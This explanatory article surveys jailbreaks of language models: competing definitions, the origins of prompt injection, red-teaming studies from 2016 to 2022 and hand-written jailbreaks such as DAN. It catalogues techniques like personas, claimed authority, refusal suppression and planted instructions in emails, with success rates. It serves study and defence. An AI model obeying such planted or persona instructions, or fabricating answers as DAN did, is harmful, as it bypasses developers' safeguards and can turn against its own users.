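# Jailbreaks of language models: definitions, kinds of attack and the history of red teaming

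## What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers built safeguards to prevent. For example, a user whose request was refused may get an answer by reworking it as a scene in a play, translating it into another language or adding a string of odd characters to the end. The word also refers to the technique behind such an input. Developers look for jailbreaks to block them, academics study them to learn why safety measures fail, and many other people want what the model withholds. Red teaming is the authorised form of this search, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's failures.

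### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a huge body of writing. To produce an answer, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The input text is called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually combines the user's message with a system prompt, in which the company that runs the product sets out the model's role and rules. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens.

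A model trained only to predict text continues a request for help with a fraud as smoothly as a request for a soup recipe. Developers therefore use safety training to teach it to refuse some requests. Typically, people or another model rate its responses, and developers then shift the weights towards the responses that rate well. Refusals of forbidden requests rate well, so the model becomes likely to refuse requests of that kind. Safety training does not usually remove the underlying ability, and the model could still produce many responses other than a refusal.

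Many products add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic study of jailbreaks, distinguishes such filters from measures taken in training. When a company uses both, an attacker has to get a forbidden request past the input filter, the model itself and the output filter.

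### The word

The term "jailbreak" comes from older computing. On Unix-like operating systems, the chroot command confines a program to one part of the file system, which administrators call a jail, and the word may have started with tools for breaking out of it. iPhone owners gave it its modern sense of removing limits that Apple had built into the phone, often to install software from outside Apple's store. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, social media users began to trade "jailbreaks" for it too.

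Jailbreaking a chatbot is like jailbreaking a phone in that a customer overcomes a restriction the vendor imposed. The methods differ, because the phone's owner alters its software, while most people who jailbreak a chatbot change only their own wording.

### Competing definitions

Everyone agrees that rewording a refused request so that it succeeds is a jailbreak, but people disagree about borderline cases. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) observed in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, that the field had no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. By 2026, what counts as one had become a legal dispute.

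Wei and colleagues define jailbreaks in terms of restricted behaviours, which are behaviours that developers trained the model to avoid. These are often harmful (their mild example is a question about tools for cutting down a stop sign), but they need not be. The category also includes leaking personal data and inventing personal details about the model. Given a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt, P′.

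Wei and colleagues label a result "Good Bot" if the model refused P′, "Bad Bot" if it gave an on-topic response to the original P, and "Unclear" otherwise, for instance if the reply misses the point of the disguised request. They deliberately left out the quality of the answer because they wanted to know whether refusals could be bypassed. They report only anecdotally that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. Confident nonsense in response to a dangerous question still counts as "Bad Bot", so the definition provides little information about capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

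Jailbreaks differ from adversarial examples, which researchers began studying earlier. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, such as a photograph that a program mislabels after someone changes a few pixels. Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak aims to get the model to do something it is able to do.

Chao and colleagues put the matter as a search problem:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \mathrm{True}$$

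G is the goal, the forbidden behaviour that the attacker wants from the model, stated plainly. LLM is the target model, and LLM(P) is its response to the prompt P. 𝒯 is the set of tokens that the model can read, and 𝒯* is the set of all sequences of those tokens, of any length. JUDGE is a function that takes the response and the goal and returns True if the response fulfils the goal. In practice the judge is a person, a rule or another model. A prompt P that satisfies the condition, and so gets the model to comply, is called an eliciting prompt. It is usually rewritten from the goal.

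The search covers every possible sequence of tokens, so P does not have to be readable, and gibberish that works is as good a solution as a coherent story. The judge compares the response with G, not with P, so an attack fails if it disguises the request so thoroughly that the model answers only the disguise. Unlike a verbal definition, the formula also suits automation, because any procedure that can propose a prompt and read the judge's verdict can work on the problem.

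The notation LLM(P) also simplifies by implying that each prompt has one response. A real model picks its tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Wei and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice, to zero. The definition also depends on who chooses the goals. Chao and colleagues drew up 100 goals that fall under OpenAI's usage policies and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a business model for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. They concede that some of the supposedly harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about which to refuse. The same response may therefore count as a jailbreak for one company's model and be acceptable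 for another's.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems under the name ATLAS, uses a much wider definition. Its *LLM Jailbreak* defines the term as any way of getting a model to circumvent its safety training or guardrails, whether by prompting or by changing the weights or the safety mechanisms. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, edit or remove parts of it, or remove the filters around it. People share the resulting "uncensored" models on public websites. MITRE also considers forbidden actions as well as forbidden text, such as when an attacker jailbreaks a model to use the tools it controls.

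This brings the word back close to its iPhone sense, and there is a case for it, since the attacker gets the same forbidden output either way. But prompting a model and altering it call for different defences. A company that learns of a jailbreaking prompt can update its safeguards against it, as MITRE notes providers do, but it can't update an altered copy on somebody else's computer. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Chao and colleagues would call the alteration a jailbreak, because both define the term for a fixed model where only the prompt varies. Research on how to find jailbreaks mostly uses this narrower sense.

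### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a guessing game around a chatbot. In the system prompt, the developer gives the bot the secret word, "marmalade", and allows it to give hints but forbids it to say the word. A player's goal G is to make the bot say it. The judge is a rule that returns True if "marmalade" appears in the response and False otherwise.

The player first submits the goal unchanged, asking for the secret word. The bot declines and offers a hint about breakfast. The reply doesn't contain "marmalade", so JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is False and this P fails. The player then rewrites the goal as a different task, asking for a short rhyme about a breakfast table that mentions the answer to the game among the dishes. The bot writes the rhyme, and its third line contains "marmalade", so the result is True and the request for a rhyme is an eliciting prompt. Under the labels of Wei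 and colleagues, the first reply is a Good Bot and the second a Bad Bot. A rhyme that mentioned only toast and tea would be Unclear.

The player could instead ask for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the word, in order. A reader can see the word down the margin, but the rule returns False because it checks only for an unbroken "marmalade". Whether this was a jailbreak depends on who or what is judging, and the judges that researchers use make mistakes of this sort at very different rates.

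### Compliance and leaked instructions

If the bot had given the word when the player first asked, few people would call it a jailbreak, because the player would not have got around the rule. The same goes for a model that answers a plainly worded harmful request because its safety training missed the topic or because it never had any. The definition in *Jailbroken* excludes such cases, since it requires a modified prompt and a behaviour that the model had learned to avoid. To meet the second condition, Wei and colleagues took one set of requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own red teaming, and from a larger set they kept only requests that both companies' models declined.

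Chao and colleagues' formula has no such condition. P may be identical to G, in which case a model without any safety training yields a "jailbreak" for every goal on the list. A high success rate against a model that also answers the plain requests is therefore evidence about its safety training, but almost none about the attack.

System-prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal the hidden instructions it runs under. It is best thought of as a goal of an attack rather than a method. MITRE, for instance, lists discovering system information among the things a person may do with a jailbroken model. Often no jailbreak is necessary, because nothing in the model's training or instructions forbids it to repeat its system prompt.

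### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack most closely related to jailbreaking and most often confused with it. In prompt injection, untrusted text makes an application's model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. More than one person discovered it in 2022. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), by the AI security start-up Preamble, records that the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May and published its account on 22 September. NCC Group, a security firm, credits the private report to Jon Cefalu of Preamble and the public disclosure to Riley Goodside, who had already posted a demonstration on Twitter on 11 September.

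Goodside's example was harmless. He asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English into French, but the text was an order to ignore that request and output a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later the programmer Simon Willison called the attack prompt injection, now its usual name. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) compared it to SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases. If a website builds database commands by pasting visitors' unchecked input into a template, a visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database will execute it. Willison also showed that the attack could extract the hidden prompt, by having GPT-3 append a copy of its instructions to the "translation". In August 2025 Willison (2025) credited the name to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva,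 who had used the phrase on 13 May 2022.

Database programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing designs, in which instructions and data arrive as one text.

Many people came to use "prompt injection" for any kind of trick with a prompt. Willison objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of the model, which requires joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

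Willison's standard example is an assistant that can read and send its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner, and the message contains an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger. Safety training would not lead a model to refuse, since forwarding sales figures is an ordinary task for such an assistant. The harm comes from following the stranger's instruction, and the victim is the user, who in a typical jailbreak is the attacker. Willison concluded that a product trained to detect jailbreaks may let the email through. Writing in March 2024 about the models of that time, he also considered prompt injection far more serious than jailbreaking, because the usual damage from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot and he knew of no real crime that had depended on a jailbreak.

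The distinction is useful but not sharp, as Willison acknowledges. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, which is joined to the user's text, so an attack on those rules meets both definitions. In the guessing game, the rule is in the system prompt and the player's text follows it, so by Willison's test the request for a rhyme is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. If the developer had instead trained the model never to say "marmalade", the request would be only a jailbreak.

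Not everyone accepts the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, files jailbreaking under prompt injection in its 2025 list, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar Security attributes the same view to MITRE, although MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for jailbreaks. Sander Schulhoff wrote on the teaching site Learn Prompting in December 2024 that he had once considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection, but changed his mind after an exchange between Goodside, Willison and others. New attacks still raise questions about what the terms cover. In August 2026 Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that an attack in which a coding agent ran malware was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction planted by the attacker.

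### Terms for comparing attacks

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden goals, while a narrow jailbreak works only for one goal or a small set of them. The request for a breakfast rhyme is narrow if it works only because marmalade belongs on a breakfast table, but universal if asking for verse gets the bot past every rule in its instructions. A universal jailbreak is more useful because a person who has one can keep asking new questions without any further work.

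Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and its gradients, which are computed from the weights and show how a small change in the input would change the output. This is possible with open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as an ordinary customer does. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker with black-box access through a chat window, who could not change the system prompt or message history but could revise a prompt based on earlier answers. Some attacks require an intermediate level of access. For example, one attack in the public ranking kept by Chao and colleagues needs the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but not the weights.

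An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was found on. Transfer makes white-box methods a concern even for companies that keep their weights secret, since an attacker can work out a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one. An attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that a model is safe. As Chao and colleagues point out, trying prompts found on an undefended model against a defended one gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, and a fair test of a defence uses attacks designed against that defence.

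The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of goals, or of attempts, that the judge counts as fulfilled. The two counts can differ widely. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds twice on eight of them and never on the other two, the rate is 80 per cent by goals but 8 per cent (16 out of 200) by attempts. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. Willison reports that in October 2025 Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, for most of which attack success rates near zero had been reported. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of them.

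People have found eliciting prompts in three main ways. The oldest is to write them by hand, trying one wording after another. According to Chao and colleagues, the slowness of this work pushed researchers towards automation. One automated method treats the formula as an optimisation problem and searches over tokens directly. It typically produces an adversarial string, a sequence of tokens, often unreadable, that the attacker adds to a request to change the response. The other automated method uses an attacker model, a language model that composes eliciting prompts or revises them after each refusal. These methods can be combined: an attacker model may start from a template that a person wrote, or only translate the goal into a language that the target's safety training hardly covered.

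## Red teaming before ChatGPT, 1960s to 2022

Before ChatGPT, researchers were already writing hostile prompts by hand and generating them with an attacker model. They called this work red teaming, a term from computer security, which had taken it from the American military.

### War games and break-ins

The term "red teaming" dates from the 1960s. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to Cold War simulations in which American planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran some of the early exercises. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, also used a red team and a blue team to consider which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. The name later came to cover almost any group whose job is to think like an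 opponent or argue against the accepted view.

In computer security, a red team breaks into an organisation at the organisation's own request. A penetration test is a milder exercise in which hired hackers attack a system whose owners expect them. A red team may also trick employees or enter the building, and the defenders, known as the blue team, get no warning. The client's permission distinguishes this work from crime. The client and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which state what is off limits, and testers who enter buildings often carry a letter naming people who can vouch for them. Afterwards the testers report the weaknesses they found so that the organisation can fix them.

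A penetration tester usually knows whether an attack worked, because the tester either has the administrator's password or doesn't. With a chatbot, somebody has to judge whether a reply is bad enough to count as a failure, and the answer can depend on the previous message. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is friendly encouragement unless the other person has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The attacker needs no technical skill beyond typing. There is seldom a faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or screen its output, then test it again in case the change caused a new problem.

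Microsoft met this kind of failure in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot it had put on Twitter. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) recount in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that the company took Tay down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. These users were not authorised testers, and they exposed the weakness in public. Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote afterwards that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

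### Attack, label, retrain

The first organised attempts to find such failures in advance came from Facebook AI Research. The target that Dinan and colleagues chose was a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, the sort of program a company might use to protect a chatbot or a forum. Their procedure came from contests in secure programming:

1. Build a classifier, in this case from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.
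2. Break it, by asking crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to write messages that they consider offensive but that the classifier labels safe.
3. Fix it, by retraining the classifier with the new messages included.
4. Repeat the attack on the retrained classifier.

Workers could earn up to five points a round, with two tries for each point. Their average score was 4.56 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the classifier was getting harder to fool.

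The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier, to find out whether the attack itself mattered. In a sample of 100 of these messages, 13 contained swearing. A sample of 100 from the first adversarial round contained no swearing, about twice as many negations and more figures of speech. A classifier trained on three rounds of adversarial messages had an F1 score of 67.6 on a test of adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed offences and false alarms. After the extra training, the score on the original Wikipedia comments dropped from 83.3 to 78.0.

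The improvement was also narrow, since training on one kind of attack gave limited protection against another. When Dinan and colleagues next asked workers to add an offensive line to an existing conversation, the average score against their best classifier rose again, to 2.89. Workers could now imply an insult rather than state it. In one conversation about cooking, a speaker says she loves to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count.

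*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) applied the same loop to chatbots that write their own replies, using a method called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with a bot, talking naturally while trying to goad it into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and estimated what share of the population would object to it. Three other people later checked the labels. The resulting dataset contained 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the bots had written a third of those, or roughly 10,000. Many workers simply insulted the bot or asked it something improper and waited for it to answer in kind, which is a much blunter approach than rewriting a request to get past a refusal.

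Xu and colleagues then used the conversations to train an early safeguard classifier, which screened both the user's messages and the bot's replies. If it found something offensive, the bot gave a stock apology or changed the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. They report that this worked better than earlier safety classifiers, but note that anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter. They also proposed an early form of safety training, in which they rewrote the training examples so that the chatbot itself learned to give the safe reply. The researchers recognised at the outset that either method could produce a useless bot that avoids giving offence by answering everything with "I don't know how to respond".

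### Using one model to attack another

Because crowdworkers are slow and expensive and tend to think of the same things, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used a language model to write the attacks instead. They targeted DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, which they turned into a chatbot with a hand-written prompt. The attacker was also Gopher, with different prompts. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on the conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected, judged the chatbot's replies.

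The attacker model writes a question x, the target replies with y, and the judge returns r(x, y), its estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The researchers wanted questions that a user might ask, which ruled out the unreadable strings that other groups had found by gradient search. They compared four ways of producing questions.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker model is given no examples. The researchers prompted it with the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list, until they had half a million different questions. The judge labelled 18,444 of the replies offensive, or 3.7 per cent.

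Few-shot generation adds examples to the prompt. Before each new question, the researchers placed five of the zero-shot questions at the top of the list, drawn at random but with a strong preference for those that had worked:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)/T}, \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

A smaller T makes the preference stronger. When T is 0.1, a question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1.

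For supervised learning, the researchers changed the attacker model's weights by training it on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like them.

Reinforcement learning starts from that trained model and lets it experiment. It writes a question, receives a reward of −log(1 − r(x, y)), and has its weights adjusted to earn more. The reward is about 0.7 when the judge is undecided (r = 0.5) and 4.6 when it is nearly certain (r = 0.99). Left alone, a model trained this way tends to settle on one successful question and repeat it. The researchers countered this with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, and trained on a weighted sum:

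$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{drift}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{reward}}$$

Training reduces L. The first part of L grows as the attacker model's next-token probabilities move away from the starting model's, and the second part falls as the rewards rise. Lowering α lets training move the attacker model further from the starting model to increase the rewards.

The table gives Perez and colleagues' results for each method and for the opening questions that crowdworkers had written for Xu and colleagues. The last column measures the variety of the questions by the share of their three-word sequences that are unique.

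| Source of questions | Replies judged offensive | Questions judged offensive | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
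| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Optimising the attacker model harder raised the success rate more than tenfold but removed most of the variety in its questions. At α = 0.3, 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often led to a nasty answer. A thousand versions of that question would show a developer only one weakness. The success rate does not measure this lack of variety, which is a reason to distrust it as a summary of what a red team has achieved.

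However, a much smaller attacker model, with 7 billion weights, avoided the trade-off. With an extreme preference for successful examples (T = 0.001), its few-shot generation drew offensive replies 13.4 per cent of the time and lost no variety. But its questions had become more provocative. More than a third were offensive themselves, about the same as for the crowdworkers, and offensive answers to innocent questions are the more interesting failures.

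All these figures depend on the judge, which was right about 84.5 per cent of the time on test conversations from the earlier dataset. When few replies are truly offensive, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the count. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check the flagged replies when a classifier is prone to false alarms.

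Automation found problems that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the crowdworkers' conversations. The researchers also traced some failures to a cause, such as a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. They also looked for other harms. In response to the half-million questions, the chatbot gave 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training text. When the attacker model produced 100,000 questions about telephone numbers, 3,206 replies contained one, and some of those were real helplines that the chatbot offered in the wrong context. In longer conversations between the two models, the chatbot's replies tended to grow more offensive, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

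Perez and colleagues saw that outsiders could do the same. The developer has to deal with every attack, because an outsider needs only one that works. But the developer can test before release, without usage limits and with access to the training data.

### Does safety training make a model harder to attack?

Gopher had a prompt to keep it civil and no safety training. Later in 2022, Anthropic compared models with different degrees of protection, using human attackers on a far larger scale than Facebook had. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion weights. Each size came in four types:

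- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, to make it act as an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies each time, and a scoring model picked out the least harmful two.
- The RLHF model had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of safety training that adjusts the weights to earn high marks from the same scoring model.

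The interface assigned each worker a model at random without identifying it. Anthropic asked workers to make the assistant behave badly, on any topic they could tolerate. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure at each turn and produced labelled pairs. Anthropic trained the scoring model on pairs from attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why that model received 17,739 of the attacks.

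The researchers measured success in two ways. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by their own account they succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The scoring model also rated the harmlessness of each of the assistant's replies, and the researchers used the lowest score in the conversation as the score for the attack.

The study's best-known finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the harmlessness score, while the other three types showed no trend with size. This finding is weaker than it sounds because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise the same score, so the larger ones may only have become better at producing responses that the scoring model rated highly. The workers' own ratings, a more independent check, showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

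On both measures, rejection sampling made attacks hardest, and the 14 examples of good behaviour made almost no difference. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that rejection sampling worked by making the assistant evasive, like the useless bot. The result for the 14 examples surprised them because the same prompt had done well in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs, but people are a harder test because they can read a reply and try again.

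Even people disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and gave their own ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32 for the five-point rating and 0.49 after the researchers reduced it to a yes or no. Some attacks asked for dangerous technical instructions, and neither the workers nor the researchers could be sure whether the answers would have been useful. Ganguli and colleagues listed the definition of a successful attempt among the field's open questions. It was still open four years later, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) appeared.

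The choice of attackers also shaped the data. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. Because many workers were paid by the task, some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. No one asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, not counting engineering or computing, and Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare their methods with automated ones. They also published the attacks, hoping others would use them to build classifiers and automated red teams.

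The models in these studies are long obsolete, and the percentages don't measure how current ones behave. Testers still divide the work between people and programs, however. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites lessons from testing 100 generative AI products, including that automation allows broader testing and that human oversight remains indispensable. Companies and governments later recruited human attackers through public contests as well.

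### Why these were not yet jailbreaks

Neither Perez and colleagues nor Ganguli and colleagues call their attacks jailbreaks. The simplest explanation is that people began to use the word for chatbots only after ChatGPT appeared, but the studies also had a different aim.

Unlike the judge in Chao and colleagues' formula, r(x, y) does not check the response against a goal G. Any offensive reply therefore counted as a success, even one to an innocent question about superpowers, whether or not the attacker had wanted it. These red teams were looking for anything that might go wrong, as a developer should before release.

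Neither Gopher nor Anthropic's plain language models had safety training to get around, so an offensive reply from one of them would not count as a jailbreak under Wei and colleagues' definition.

The modern idea of a jailbreak does apply to attacks on Anthropic's RLHF models, because these models had learned to avoid harmful replies. While testing informally, Anthropic's staff found that an RLHF model asked to play a malevolent character would produce the offensive material it was supposed to avoid. They called such requests "roleplay attacks". The crowdworkers' 38,961 attempts included none of these attacks, which Ganguli and colleagues mention among the limitations of their data.

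## Hand-written jailbreaks and why they worked, from December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free and had safety training, so very many people could now try to get past a model's refusals. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Researchers soon began to collect the prompts, interview the people who wrote them and study why they worked.

### The first week

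According to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that collected examples from Twitter, users broke ChatGPT's safeguards almost immediately and had several methods by the end of the day. In *A new AI game*, posted on 4 December, Willison (2022) described one of that week's pastimes, getting the chatbot to suggest crimes.

*Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* retested a collection of these methods nearly a week after the release. One method was to tell ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode. This had worked on 4 December, but in the retest ChatGPT replied that it had only a default mode. The post rated the method as only partially patched.

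### DAN and its revisions

The most famous jailbreak of the period was a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Its inventor, a Reddit user called walkerspider, was a college student studying electrical engineering. He told Business Insider that he had the idea while reading a ChatGPT forum where other users were making "evil" versions of the chatbot. Neowin's *ChatGPT Reddit users create DAN*, relaying a CNBC report, dates the character to December 2022.

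Users told ChatGPT to play another AI model that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, they got swearing, slurs and conspiracy theories this way. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a student who asked for an opinion of Hitler and got one from DAN, one such character. ChatGPT would normally have deflected the question.

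Much of what DAN produced was made up. In an early exchange that Kotaku reproduced, walkerspider asked ChatGPT for the date and time. ChatGPT replied as itself that it could not provide them, but as DAN it gave both and falsely claimed that it could access any information it wanted. A jailbreak that tells a model never to admit ignorance can get past a refusal and still give the attacker little useful information.

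OpenAI updated its safeguards, and users revised the DAN character. Vice dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023, and both DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM ("Simple DAN") to 7 February. By then, OpenAI seemed to have added filters. Some versions included a points system, in which DAN started with a stock of tokens and lost some at each refusal. One user thought ChatGPT complied out of "fear". But the points existed only in the text of the conversation, so they may have worked as one more instruction to stay in character.

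Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested several versions of DAN in the spring of 2023. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. A quarter of the test questions concerned political campaigning and government decisions, and ChatGPT answered those every time. Without them, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts. Liu and colleagues think DAN 5.0 did worse because OpenAI had learned to block it. If so, the figures reflect how far OpenAI had caught up with each version, and DAN 5.0 may have worked as well as DAN 9.0 when it was new.

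### Kinds of prompt

Most hand-written jailbreaks use one or more of six techniques. The examples use the earlier guessing game, in which a bot must not say the secret word "marmalade".

- A persona gives the model a character with different rules. The player asks the bot to speak as a retired quizmaster who no longer keeps secrets.
- Fiction places the request inside a story. The player asks for a scene in which a contestant finally hears the answer.
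- Claimed authority gives the model a reason to think the rule doesn't apply. The player says that the developer has sent them to check the word's spelling.
- Refusal suppression rules out the usual ways of declining. The player forbids the bot to apologise or to change the subject.
- Encoding disguises the text. The player writes the question in Morse code.
- Translation moves the request into another language. The player asks in Welsh.

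DAN was mainly a persona, but the prompt also told ChatGPT not to say that it couldn't do something, which is refusal suppression.

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, into ten patterns and three broader types. Many prompts fell under more than one type. Pretending, which covers personas and invented settings, appeared in 97 per cent. Privilege escalation, where the user claims or simulates a special mode with fewer restrictions, appeared in 18 per cent. Attention shifting, which changes the task to something like translating or continuing a text, appeared in 6 per cent. They suggest that pretending was so common because it is easy, whereas a translation trick requires knowing two languages and a programming trick requires some knowledge of computing.

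They combined each of the 78 prompts with 40 forbidden questions and ran every combination five times on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, for a total of 31,200 queries. By their counts, the prompts succeeded 87 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent on GPT-4, or 83 and 66 per cent without the two topics that ChatGPT never refused. On hateful, violent and similar content, the rate was 73 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45 per cent on GPT-4.

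Their ranking of the ten patterns is less reliable, because the collection had only two prompts of each kind at the top and bottom. Prompts that asked ChatGPT to simulate being jailbroken had the highest success rate, 93.5 per cent, and prompts that disguised the question as a computer program had the lowest, 69 per cent. The program prompts sometimes failed because ChatGPT explained the code instead of answering the question inside it, so an attacker who disguises a request has to leave it clear enough for the model to answer.

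### How prompts spread and how long they lasted

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered a much larger collection of 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Three people independently checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

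The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 79 per cent posted only one, but 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Until August 2023, most prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied over 75 per cent of them. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took more than 100 days to spread from Discord to other platforms.

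The researchers found such families by measuring how many edits it would take to turn one prompt into another and grouping those that were similar. About nine-tenths of the 131 resulting groups had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger groups lasted 208 days on average and spread to seven sources. The original DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread group, which stopped spreading after October 2023.

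The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, 1.5 times as long as an ordinary shared prompt, but length had no significant relationship with success. Most jailbreaks were similar in meaning to ordinary requests for role play, so a filter that blocked role play would also block many harmless games.

To measure how often the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues wrote 390 questions with GPT-4's help, 30 for each of 13 topics in OpenAI's usage policy. They paired each question with each of 55 prompts, five from every large group, and gave each pair to six models five times. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question.

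| Model | Plain questions | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
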